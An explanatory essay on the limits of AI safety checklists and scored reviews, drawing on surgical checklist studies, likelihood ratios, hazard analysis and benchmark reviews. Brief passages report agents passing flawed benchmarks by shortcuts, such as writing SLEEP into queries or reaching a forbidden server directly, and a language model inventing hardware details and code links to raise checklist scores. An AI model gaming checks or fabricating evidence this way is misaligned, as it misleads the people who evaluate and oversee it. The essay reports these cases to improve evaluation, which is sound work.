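# What checklists and scored reviews can and cannot show about AI safety

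## Checklists, scored reviews and the three claims they are used to support

A checklist is a fixed list of things to do or confirm, each marked yes or no. A scored review rates an AI system, or the company behind it, on several points and usually combines the ratings into a total or a grade. An item is a single question, criterion or indicator in either. Companies run such reviews before releasing a product, governments use them to decide which safeguards a system needs, buyers use them to compare suppliers, and campaign groups use them to embarrass developers into improving.

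People often use the results of checklists and scored reviews to support broader claims than the reviewers intended. A hospital manager who hears that an AI product has passed its safety review wants to know whether patients can use it, but the review's designers may have wanted to check something much narrower, such as whether the product team had documented its tests. How much a pass or a grade should change someone's confidence that the system is safe depends on the kind of instrument that produced it and the claim it is used to support.

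Most of these instruments are new. When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) appeared, only four companies had published a safety framework, and another 13 had promised one. A safety framework is a company's policy for keeping the risks of its most capable systems to an acceptable level. Safety tests and company policies have since become more common, though Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes their growth as uneven and slower than the spread of AI.

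### Four instruments and who uses them

The simplest of them is the release checklist, which a product team works through before it ships. Partnership on AI includes a "Guidance Checklist" in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. It has separate versions for closed development, restricted release and open release. Some companies run more intensive reviews, in which specialists examine the product as well as the paperwork. Microsoft reports in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) that it carried out more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI features and products between July 2025 and June 2026. Checklists and reviews of this kind are used to decide whether a feature can go out and what the team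 has to fix or add first.

A regulator's questionnaire can sort projects by how much care they need, rather than pass or fail them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about a project's risks and 41 about what the department has done to reduce them. Federal departments must complete it for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). The weighted answers place the project on one of four impact levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The level determines the safeguards, such as the type of peer review and the degree of human involvement in decisions. One completed form in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, from an earlier version of the tool, covers a system that helps staff prioritise active claims. It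 scored 30 points, which put it at Level I, so it needed no peer review. That low score does not measure how well the system works. Oddly, under the tool's instructions, an official who does not know the answer to a question should pick the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, this gives an unknown risk the same score as the most reassuring answer.

Graded indexes assess whole companies. The best known is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators. The institute says the index is meant to make safety practices comparable and to create reputational pressure. Buyers also read it, and eWeek, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), warned them that the scores "are not certifications" of how individual models perform in use. The 2024 grading rubric is narrower. It gives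 governments, academics and civil society seven criteria and 21 indicators for grading a company's safety framework from A to F. One criterion is credibility, meaning how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company adheres to it. The rubric treats adherence separately, so a grader could give a framework top marks for credibility without having seen the system to which the company applies it.

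The fourth instrument, a test set with written marking criteria, examines the AI system most directly. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) started from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and physicians made 1,000 variants of them. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how far the benefit outweighed the harm. The researchers could then mark both what an AI system recommended and what it left out. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error with the potential for severe harm, and most of those errors were omissions. Developers can use such results to find weaknesses, and hospitals can use them to choose between tools. A doctor does not have to do the marking each time. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests health assistants that talk to patients,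 uses a panel of automated graders, which are language models that score another system's answers against written criteria. They mark each conversation on six dimensions, and a critical violation, such as missing the symptoms of an emergency, forces a score of 1.

### Improved, conforming, safe enough

In an invented example, a hospital wants to offer its patients an AI assistant for questions about their medicines. It expects 200,000 conversations a year, and its pharmacists will tolerate one dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations, or about two a year. The supplier reports good news, which could take any of three forms.

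The supplier might claim that the assistant has improved. Dangerous answers used to occur once in 5,000 conversations and now occur once in 10,000, which at this hospital would mean twenty a year instead of forty. This is a real improvement for patients, but the rate is still ten times what the pharmacists can tolerate.

The supplier might instead claim conformity, which means that the assistant meets the items of a stated list or standard. The list might require a policy on high-risk medicines, a pharmacist's review of that policy, a test of the assistant and a complaints procedure. Someone can confirm that all four exist, but the pharmacist may have overlooked an interaction between two common drugs, and the test may have covered only adults. A safe assistant can also fail to conform because nobody signed a form.

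The hospital needs to support the claim that the assistant is safe enough, meaning that the rate of dangerous answers in conversations with its patients is at most one in 100,000. This claim specifies a use, a kind of harm and a limit. If any of the three is missing, it is hard to say what would count against the claim. Certifying safety means vouching for such a claim to a stated standard of evidence. People who try to do this use certificates or safety cases, which are structured arguments with the evidence attached.

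The medical test set shows why the limit has to come from outside the test. A potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases is much better than 24.6%, and better still than the 37% that Wu and colleagues found for doing nothing, which they scored as a reference. Whether 2.9% is safe enough depends on who receives the advice. That rate might be acceptable for a specialist who checks every line, but it may not be for a patient who acts on the advice alone. Further scoring can't determine which of these uses the hospital intends.

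People shift from claims about conformity to claims about safety without noticing, often in the middle of a sentence. Microsoft's account of Copilot Health, the part of its Copilot chatbot that takes health questions and medical records, is an example. A Sensitive Use review before release identified two risks, answers with no credible source and answers that lacked the context of the person asking. To address them, the team applied a National Academy of Medicine framework for judging health sources, added Harvard Health answer cards for more than 500 common conditions and treatments, and designed the product to ask follow-up questions. Members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians evaluated it.

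The statements so far describe what the team did, and an auditor with access could confirm each one. But Microsoft also writes that the team used large-scale automated testing "to ensure that responses are safe, accurate, and helpful". The word "ensure" makes this a claim about the product as well as the team's work. The case study contains neither a rate of harmful answers nor a limit on that rate, so a reader cannot check the claim about the product. Microsoft could have started by reporting how many test conversations contained a serious error and how many it was prepared to accept.

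Microsoft does not claim to have certified anything. It opened Copilot Health to selected adult users in the United States in May 2026, as a company would if it still had things to learn, and the steps it lists may well have made the product safer. The problem comes later, when someone shortens the case study to "clinically reviewed, safe" on a procurement slide, which can mislead readers even though nobody has lied.

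### How far a pass should move a belief

Conformity can still be evidence of safety. If safe systems pass a review more often than unsafe ones do, a pass should raise the hospital's confidence, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the probability of the result if the system is safe enough, divided by the probability of the same result if it is not. The rule for using it is short when beliefs take the form of odds:

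odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 90% of acceptable systems, meaning those safe enough for the use in question, pass a certain review, and that 60% of unacceptable systems pass it too. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. If the odds that a system is acceptable were even before the review, a pass raises them to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. That is an increase of only 10 percentage points from a review that may have taken months. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, which lowers even odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

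The same sum is easier to see with whole systems. Put 200 of them through the review, half acceptable and half not:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Fail | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Of the 150 that pass, 90 are acceptable, which is 60%. Of the 50 that fail, 10 are, which is 20%.

In this review, a fail changes the odds that a system is acceptable by a factor of four, and a pass by a factor of only one and a half. Other reviews can have the opposite pattern, depending on their pass rates. Let *a* be the pass rate for acceptable systems and *b* the lower pass rate for unacceptable ones. A pass multiplies the odds by *a*/*b*, and a fail divides them by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). The second factor is larger exactly when *a* + *b* is more than 1. In this review the rates add up to 1.5. In a much harsher review, which 60% of acceptable systems and only 10% of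 unacceptable ones pass, they add up to 0.7, so a pass changes the odds more than a fail does. A pass multiplies the odds by 6, raising even odds to about 86%. A fail multiplies them by about 0.44, lowering even odds only to 31%, because many acceptable systems also fail. Roughly speaking, the more easily systems pass a review, the weaker the evidence from a pass and the stronger the evidence from a fail. If every system passes, the ratio for a pass is 1 and the review provides no information.

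The starting odds also matter. If a buyer thinks that only one in ten systems of this kind is acceptable, a pass from the lenient review should raise that estimate to about 14%, not 60%. Passes from two such reviews would raise even odds to 69%, but only if the second review has an independent chance of catching a bad system. If both teams read the same documents from the supplier, the second pass adds little.

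These pass rates are invented, and a real buyer will rarely know the true ones. The 60% is the hardest to measure, because someone would have to collect systems already known to be unacceptable, put them through the review and count how many passed. Without such a count, a buyer can at least ask the supplier which unacceptable systems the review has stopped.

The case for trusting a fail over a pass is strong in one area, tests for dangerous capabilities such as the ability to break into computers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that these tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way. In their 2024 example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows on a test called CyberSecEval 2. Another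 project, Naptime, put different supporting software around the same model, which then exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A reviewer with a limit of 10% would have passed the model in the first set-up and failed it in the second.

A harmless model almost never produces a successful attack, so the ratio for a demonstrated attack is tiny and brings the odds of safety close to zero. A clean result is likely from a harmless model, but it is also quite likely from a dangerous one that nobody has tested hard enough, so the ratio for a clean result is not far above 1. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that such tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do, however thorough the testers are, as long as the method is to watch its behaviour. This strong conclusion concerns capabilities, so it does not carry over unchanged to the hospital,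 where the question is how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong.

### Sensitive deployments

How much confidence is enough depends on who gets hurt if it is misplaced. A sensitive deployment is a use in which an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or physical safety. Microsoft has a similar internal trigger for extra scrutiny. Its *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* defines a sensitive use as one in which the AI might lead directly to the denial of consequential services such as housing or healthcare, might create a significant risk of physical, emotional or psychological harm, or might significantly restrict human rights. This is somewhat wider than the definition above because it includes emotional harm and privacy.

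Whether an AI deployment is sensitive depends more on the use than on the technology. Microsoft describes a law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition for three purposes: checking drivers at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The company's working group on sensitive uses reviewed all three. It declined to support the traffic stops because it judged that the technology and its surroundings were not mature enough to contain the harm from mistakes. It supported a proof of concept inside the prisons, on condition that humans stayed in control and staff were trained. By the same reasoning, using the language model behind the hospital's medicines assistant to write the canteen's weekly menu would not be a sensitive deployment, unless patients also asked it about allergens such as nuts.

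The medicines assistant is a sensitive use because a wrong dose can put someone in intensive care. If the probability that a system is acceptable is 60% after a pass, there is still a 40% chance that it is unacceptable. A manager might reasonably accept that risk for a tool that suggests meeting times and fix problems as they appear, but the hospital would need much more assurance.

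## What checklists improve, and under what conditions

A checklist can make a system safer even when passing it is weak evidence that the system is safe enough, because people may fix problems as they work through it. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from surgery, where researchers have counted deaths and complications before and after hospitals adopted a checklist. The evidence from AI work is thinner, and much of it concerns what people wrote on the form.

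### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points in an operation. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm that everyone knows about any allergies and that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. Before the first cut, the team members introduce themselves by name and role, and confirm that the patient has had antibiotics within the last hour if the operation calls for them. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the count of needles, sponges and instruments is complete. The list is there because surgical teams can skip these steps even though they know them well.

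In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Toronto and Seattle to a district hospital in rural Tanzania. They compared one group of patients from before the checklist was introduced with another from afterwards, recording deaths and major complications in hospital for up to 30 days after surgery. Per 1,000 patients, there were seven fewer deaths and 40 fewer patients with complications with the checklist.

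Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the surgical safety checklist. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) treated this as a natural experiment and compared, for each of 101 hospitals, three months of operations before the checklist was introduced with three months after.

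| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Size of the "before" group | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| Size of the "after" group | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Both decreases in the eight hospitals were statistically significant, but neither decrease in Ontario was. Among individual complications in Ontario, unplanned returns to the operating room fell significantly, from 1.94% to 1.78%, while deep vein thrombosis and ventilator use became slightly more common.

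### Why the two results differ

Differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. In Ontario, about 61% of the operations were day cases and one in five was on the eye, so there were few deaths to prevent. The fairer comparison is with the earlier study's four hospitals in rich countries, where deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either. The Ontario result rules out anything like a halving of the odds of death but leaves room for a modest benefit, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 20% lower to 3% higher.

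The complication rates are harder to reconcile. They fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the rich-country hospitals but hardly changed in Ontario. Urbach and colleagues took their counts from administrative records, which they concede may have missed some changes.

The earlier study may also have overstated the effect. It had no control group, and people tend to perform better when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the result did not depend on having an observer in the operating room. But staff could know about the study without an observer present, so this check only partly rules out the Hawthorne effect.

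The researchers tracked six of the steps on the list, such as the sponge count and the timing of antibiotics. At one hospital, staff carried out all six for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the list, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The briefings and introductions, which nobody could measure, may have caused the drop, or something other than the list may have.

The mechanism is much easier to see at another hospital. The share of patients who got their antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. That fall is large enough to account for the hospital's whole drop in complications, although staff never completed all six steps for any patient in either period.

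Staff can also tick off a checklist without doing the checks. After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals as a whole always reported using the list in at least 98% of operations. Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, whose editorial accompanied the study, thought perfect compliance unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the list was mandatory but staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the list, the odds of death there were 77% lower among patients with a completed list and 57% higher among patients without one.

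Staff are likely to skip the paperwork when a patient arrives close to death, which would produce the pattern in the Dutch figures even if the list did nothing. The figures therefore don't prove that the list works when people really use it. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the list for 38% of emergency operations. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains much of the bad outcome for patients without a completed list.

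The two groups of hospitals also introduced the list differently. Each of the eight had a local investigator leading the project and support from management, and each learned where its own practice was weak before it started. Ontario's ministry did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme or special effort, so training alone does not explain the difference in results. Most of the other studies with large effects either added extensive team training or used a longer list that covered care from admission to discharge.

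Later research has not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies of the WHO list and found inconsistent improvement. All 13 studies in another review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, used convenience samples, meaning that the researchers studied the patients who were at hand. The surgical list probably did help in some hospitals, most plausibly where staff had been skipping an important step and then began doing it. There is much less reason to think that a government can get the same benefit by ordering hospitals to use a list and publishing how often they report using it.

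### Checklists in AI work

The AI example with the clearest numbers is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote for people who build and use agentic benchmarks. In these tests, an AI system carries out a task in several steps, such as changing a flight booking, and a program then checks the outcome. The checklist, published in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, draws on the team's own experience, published good practice and faults reported by other researchers. One item is that the agent has no access to the correct answers, and another is that any language model acting as a judge has a documented record of agreeing with humans.

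When the checklist was applied to ten popular benchmarks, seven had flawed tasks, which an agent could pass without the skill in question or fail despite having it. Seven had faults in how they checked the outcome, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

In 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the booking stays the same. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, which is higher than the score of an agent built on GPT-4o. A hospital could make the same mistake by checking its medicines assistant only for dangerous answers, because an assistant that refuses every question would pass.

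Zhu and colleagues then used the list to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent slips a command called SLEEP into a database query and learns about the database's contents from how long the reply takes. The benchmark's scoring program only checked for the word SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the database never ran the command. This flaw inflated performance by 32.5%.

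The researchers found the second fault because one checklist item recommends an automatic solver to show that each task works as intended. While running trial attacks to satisfy that item, they noticed that agents passed one kind of attack every time. The agents were supposed to trick the web application into contacting a forbidden server, but they could reach the server directly. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. Overall, Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced the overstatement of performance by 33% "in absolute terms", and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

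This made the scores more accurate without changing how well the agents could hack. It is less clear how much the list contributed, because the people who wrote it also applied it, and people who know enough to write such a list might have found the faults without one. To separate the effect of the list from the effect of expertise, researchers could give the same flawed benchmark to two equally skilled teams and the list to only one of them.

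Research conferences have used checklists for longer. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has authors answer 15 questions about their papers, such as whether they report error bars and describe the computers they used. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built on GPT-4 to which authors could submit a draft. The assistant compared their checklist answers with the paper and suggested improvements. It received 234 submissions. Among the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using it, 70% said they would change something.

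Of the 35 survey responses that described a planned change, 14 were about writing fuller justifications on the checklist, and only six were about adding details of experiments, data or computing to the paper. In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper to the assistant twice. When they revised a justification, they more than doubled its length over half the time. The study had no control group, and Goldberg and colleagues do not claim that the assistant improved the papers.

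Another test measured how easily an author could cheat. A second language model had three attempts to rewrite the checklist justifications without changing the paper, and scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In some cases the model had invented a description of the hardware or a placeholder link to code that did not exist, which would not have helped a reader reproduce the results.

Even an honest author can answer every question and still miss a serious problem, because the lists are incomplete. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compares the NeurIPS list and a similar one from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) with 22 known concerns about how researchers evaluate AI systems. The ACL list touches on eight of them and the NeurIPS list on six, and 14 have no matching item on either. The ACL list's creators intended it to make authors reflect on their work,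 according to *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), but a completed form is poor evidence that an author did so.

### When a checklist is the right tool

Four conditions seem to distinguish checklists that changed outcomes from those that mainly got boxes ticked: the checklist targets a known failure, it calls for an action someone can take on the spot, someone can stop the work, and there is feedback on outcomes. This is an inference from comparing cases, since none of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, and some conditions have better support than others.

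There is a strong case for basing a checklist on known failures. Surgeons knew that late antibiotics lead to infections, and Zhu and colleagues could write an item about hidden answers because earlier agents had found them. A checklist is much less useful for a failure nobody has thought of, or for a question on which informed people disagree. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues make this point about fairness, where a yes-or-no item can make a contested decision look like simple compliance. They suggest that the main benefit of a checklist in such cases may be the conversation it starts. A team that does not yet know how its system fails should look for failures before writing a checklist.

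The person reading a checklist item also has to be able to act on it immediately. All eight hospitals in the WHO study already had antibiotics and pulse oximeters. Because delays were common on the wards, three of them started giving the antibiotics in the same room where staff confirmed this had been done. The NeurIPS authors were less able to act. Five of them said the assistant's advice was useful but their paper had no space left for it. The organisers had also announced the assistant only eight days before the abstract deadline, which left plenty of time to lengthen a justification but little to start a new experiment.

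The evidence that somebody must be able to stop the work is thinner. The surgical checklist includes a pause before the first cut, when anyone in the room can speak up, but neither surgical study counted how often someone used it to halt an operation. In AI, the best support comes from what practitioners say. Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies and found that fairness work often depended on passionate individuals with no formal process to support them. The practitioners thought a checklist could give such people more influence if it fitted the team's existing routine and the organisation backed it. The study examined what practitioners wanted from a checklist and did not measure whether any product became fairer. Without the organisation's backing, though, an engineer could answer "no" to an item and have no power to delay the launch, so the answer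 would be recorded but not acted on.

Fit with the routine also affects whether people complete every item on a checklist. Madaio and colleagues describe how aircraft manufacturers wrote checklists that airlines seldom adapted to their own way of working. Crews skipped items they thought redundant, or ran several together, and so missed critical actions. A series of crashes in the 1980s finally prompted serious research into how pilots used the lists. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up on AI, Madaio, Chen and colleagues warn that general-purpose fairness resources can be too vague for a particular team to use.

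The two surgical studies differ most sharply in their feedback. Each of the eight hospitals had a full-time data collector who tracked what happened to the patients, while the figure Ontario's ministry published was the share of operations in which staff had used the list. A hospital could bring that figure to 100% without learning from it whether patients had done better. The CVE-Bench team could get feedback more easily, by running the agents again after each repair and checking whether the score changed.

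All four conditions can hold in the hospital example. People who take the drug methotrexate for arthritis usually take it once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can kill them. Suppose the pharmacists have seen the medicines assistant tell a patient to take it daily. They could add a release checklist item that requires a pharmacist to ask each new version 20 questions about methotrexate for arthritis before it goes live, and to confirm that no answer recommends a daily dose. This takes perhaps half an hour. The pharmacist can hold the update back if an answer is wrong, and the hospital can search its records each month to see whether the error has returned. A checklist works well for a known error like this one, but it would be a poor way to discover which other drugs the assistant gets wrong.

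### Why an average improvement is not enough for one system

Even a checklist that meets all four conditions only supports the claim that systems improve on average when people use it, so the particular assistant the hospital is buying may not have improved.

The surgical figures show that an average improvement is a poor predictor of the complication rate at one hospital. One of the eight hospitals had a complication rate of 6.1% before it used the WHO list, and five of the other seven had higher rates, up to 9.7%, after they adopted it. The hospitals had different patients and operations, so these rates can't be used to rank their surgeons. But knowing only which hospitals used the list would have been a poor guide to where complications were rare. Another hospital's death rate rose from 0.8% before the list to 1.4% after. With about 500 patients in each period, that is a rise from roughly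 four deaths to seven, which could easily be chance.

A much larger study, in Ontario, does not solve this problem for individual hospitals. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist, and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals and the usual 5% threshold, about five would show a significant change by chance alone, some in each direction. So we cannot confidently tell from the Ontario data which hospitals the checklist helped.

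Reported compliance rates also do little to help a patient choose between hospitals. In the first half of 2013, almost all of the province's 97 large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, so good and bad hospitals reported nearly the same rate.

An improvement can also be too small to meet a safety limit. Complications in the eight hospitals fell by 36%, an excellent result for a 19-item checklist. If a checklist reduced the medicines assistant's dangerous answers by the same proportion, from one in 10,000 conversations, the hospital could expect about 13 a year instead of 20. Reaching the pharmacists' limit of two would take six successive reductions of 36%.

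## Stating what the review must show and writing its items

A limit of two dangerous answers a year is useful to the hospital only if the pharmacists and the supplier would count the same answers as dangerous. The hospital therefore has to write down the claim the review will test before anyone writes an item. If it waits until the results are in, people will be tempted to fit the claim to them. For example, if the assistant does badly with elderly patients, someone may suggest that it was only meant for younger ones.

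### Writing the claim

Engineers do this routinely for simple parts. The online essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod, which might be rated for a certain load, for a certain time, within a certain temperature range. A rod can then pass for one application and fail for another. The essay also argues that checking an AI model's safety without such a standard is "meaningless", which is too strong. As commenters pointed out, a rod is just as safe whether or not anyone has written a standard for it, and if capable testers try to make a model do something dangerous and fail, that is some evidence. The author ended up defending the narrower point that people cannot reasonably claim a system is safe in some respect if they have no idea what would make it unsafe in that respect.

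For an AI system, a usable claim has six parts. The hospital might fill them in like this:

| Part of the claim | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| System version | The release delivered for review, with the hospital's own instructions and medicines database |
| Setting | The hospital's website, where patients read the answers without a member of staff checking them first |
| Users | Adult patients of the hospital and their carers |
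| Harm counted | A dangerous dosing answer that the assistant does not refer to a pharmacist |
| Tolerable rate | At most one in 100,000 conversations |
| Period | The 12 months after launch, in which the hospital expects 200,000 conversations |

The tolerable rate is an average of two such answers a year, so the count will vary from year to year. An assistant exactly at the limit would give four or more in about one year out of seven by chance.

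The word "dangerous" needs its own definition. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) used a five-point severity scale from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada in a hospital pharmacy. On this scale, 2 means a minor effect without injury, 3 means the patient may need to go into hospital or stay longer, and 5 means death or a major permanent loss of function. The hospital could call a dosing answer dangerous if a patient who followed it might plausibly suffer harm at level 3 or above. Under this definition, the hospital counts answers rather than injuries, so it doesn't have to find out whether a patient took the tablets.

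The setting and the users matter because a system can do well on one kind of question and badly on another. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT with physicians on real questions about drug treatment and found that the physicians did better. It contrasts this with another study, in which ChatGPT answered 79% of questions correctly and clinical pharmacists 66%. The questions in that study were multiple choice, while 97% of the real queries concerned a specific patient. A supplier who quotes only the multiple-choice result has given evidence about exam performance but not about how well the system answers real queries.

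Writing the claim down also shows what it leaves out. The hospital's claim does not cover wrong answers about side effects, a failure to warn that two drugs interact, or needless refusals. The hospital can write further claims to cover these or decide it doesn't need them, but a pass on the dosing claim should not reassure anyone about the rest. Real hospitals face the same choices. *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot* (Elangovan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for medication enquiries built by a team that included staff of Singapore General Hospital's pharmacy division.

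### From hazards to items

Once the claim is fixed, the pharmacists can list the ways it could be false. These are the hazards, and the items should come from them. Starting from a stock list instead tends to produce questions such as "Does the supplier have an AI ethics policy?", which may have nothing to do with the doses patients receive.

One way to find hazards is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which means going through a process step by step and thinking of how each step could fail. Hospitals adopted the method from the aerospace and car industries. At a teaching hospital in Colombo, Anjalee and colleagues had 13 pharmacists apply it to dispensing medicines to outpatients. The pharmacists worked in two teams, each meeting five times for two hours. They mapped the steps, then listed failures such as misreading a drug's name or strength, not checking the patient's age, copying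 the wrong dose onto a label, and giving instructions in a language the patient does not understand. All of these failures have counterparts in a medicines assistant.

Another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the outcome. *E-LENS* (2025) explains that a loss is an outcome the people concerned find unacceptable, and a hazard is a state in which no loss has happened yet but one could follow. The analyst then looks for actions within the system that could lead to a hazard. In the standard procedure, an action can be unsafe in four ways: it does not happen, it happens when it should not, it comes at the wrong time, or it stops too soon or goes on too long.

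The action "refer the patient to a pharmacist" could go wrong in several ways. The assistant might fail to refer someone who asks about a double dose. It might refer so many trivial questions that urgent ones have to wait. It might give the dose first and refer only after the patient has closed the page. Or the connection might drop before the pharmacist picks up. A team that thought only about wrong answers could easily miss the excess referrals and the dropped connection.

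Each hazard then becomes a requirement, and each requirement becomes one or more items. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes how every requirement can be traced to a hazard and a loss. Most checklists would also improve if every requirement had a measurable condition, a method of checking it and someone or something responsible for it, as in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a hazard analysis produced with a language model.

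For example, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) note in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* that overdosing causes preventable harm in older patients, especially those whose kidneys work poorly. The loss is a patient injured by an overdose. The hazard is that the assistant gives the usual adult dose to a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. The requirement is that, for a named list of drugs, the assistant either establishes the patient's kidney function before it gives a dose or refers the patient. The item states how many test conversations may break this requirement, which pharmacist marks them and who is responsible for the result. If a reviewer later asks why the item is there, the hospital can point to the injury it is meant to prevent.

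### Whether a safeguard exists, is adequate and works

Many checklists contain an item like "There is an escalation procedure." A supplier can truthfully answer yes if the procedure is a paragraph that nobody has read. The hospital can rewrite the item at three levels:

| What the item is about | Wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there a written procedure, in force for this release, for referring a conversation to a pharmacist? | The document |
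| Adequacy | If everyone followed the procedure, would it stop a dangerous dosing answer for every hazard on the list, at every hour when the assistant is online? | A pharmacist who did not write the procedure goes through it hazard by hazard |
| Working | In test conversations that call for a referral, does the assistant refer the patient before giving a dose, and does a pharmacist reply within 15 minutes, with no more failures than the agreed limit? | Test transcripts and response times |

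Nearly every supplier can produce a document, so a yes to the existence item is weak evidence. Checking the adequacy item might reveal that referrals go to a mailbox that pharmacists read only on weekdays. Only the item on working requires anyone to watch the assistant and the pharmacists do their jobs. How many test conversations this takes is a statistical question.

The review needs the middle level, adequacy, because a safeguard can do exactly what its designers intended and still let the harm through. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* describes chatbots for patients with rheumatic diseases that drew their answers from official treatment guidelines, a sensible protection against invented facts. The guidelines did not always reflect the latest drug approvals, so one answer wrongly stated that no JAK inhibitors, a class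 of drugs, were approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine. That answer would have passed a test of whether the chatbot followed its guidelines. Catching the error required checking whether the guidelines were up to date, which is a question of adequacy.

Conversely, a procedure can look adequate to every pharmacist who reads it and still fail because the assistant does not recognise "my water tablets" as a drug that needs a referral. The hospital needs items at all three levels for hazards that could put someone in intensive care, but one item on whether the safeguard works may be enough for a minor hazard.

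### What 210 AI safety benchmarks measure

Published safety tests seldom start from a claim of this kind. The most thorough evidence comes from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, in which Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, meaning standard test sets with a fixed way of scoring. They searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and fairness conferences and a preprint library, then sorted each benchmark by the risks it covers, how it expresses risk and how it connects to real use.

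By their count, 170 of the benchmarks (81%) cover only predefined, known risks, such as toxic language or a fixed set of tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Another 33 test for new forms of a risk researchers already expect, for instance by generating new tricks automatically. Five test for problems that are well known in other fields but that safety testers usually overlook, such as models performing worse on data unlike their training data. Two test for behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

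In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass/fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those justify their severity levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason for their levels.

A pass/fail count works in the hospital's claim because the pharmacists first decided how severe an error must be to be included. Without such a threshold, a benchmark that records "one extra paracetamol" and "methotrexate every day" as one failure each can give the more dangerous system the better score.

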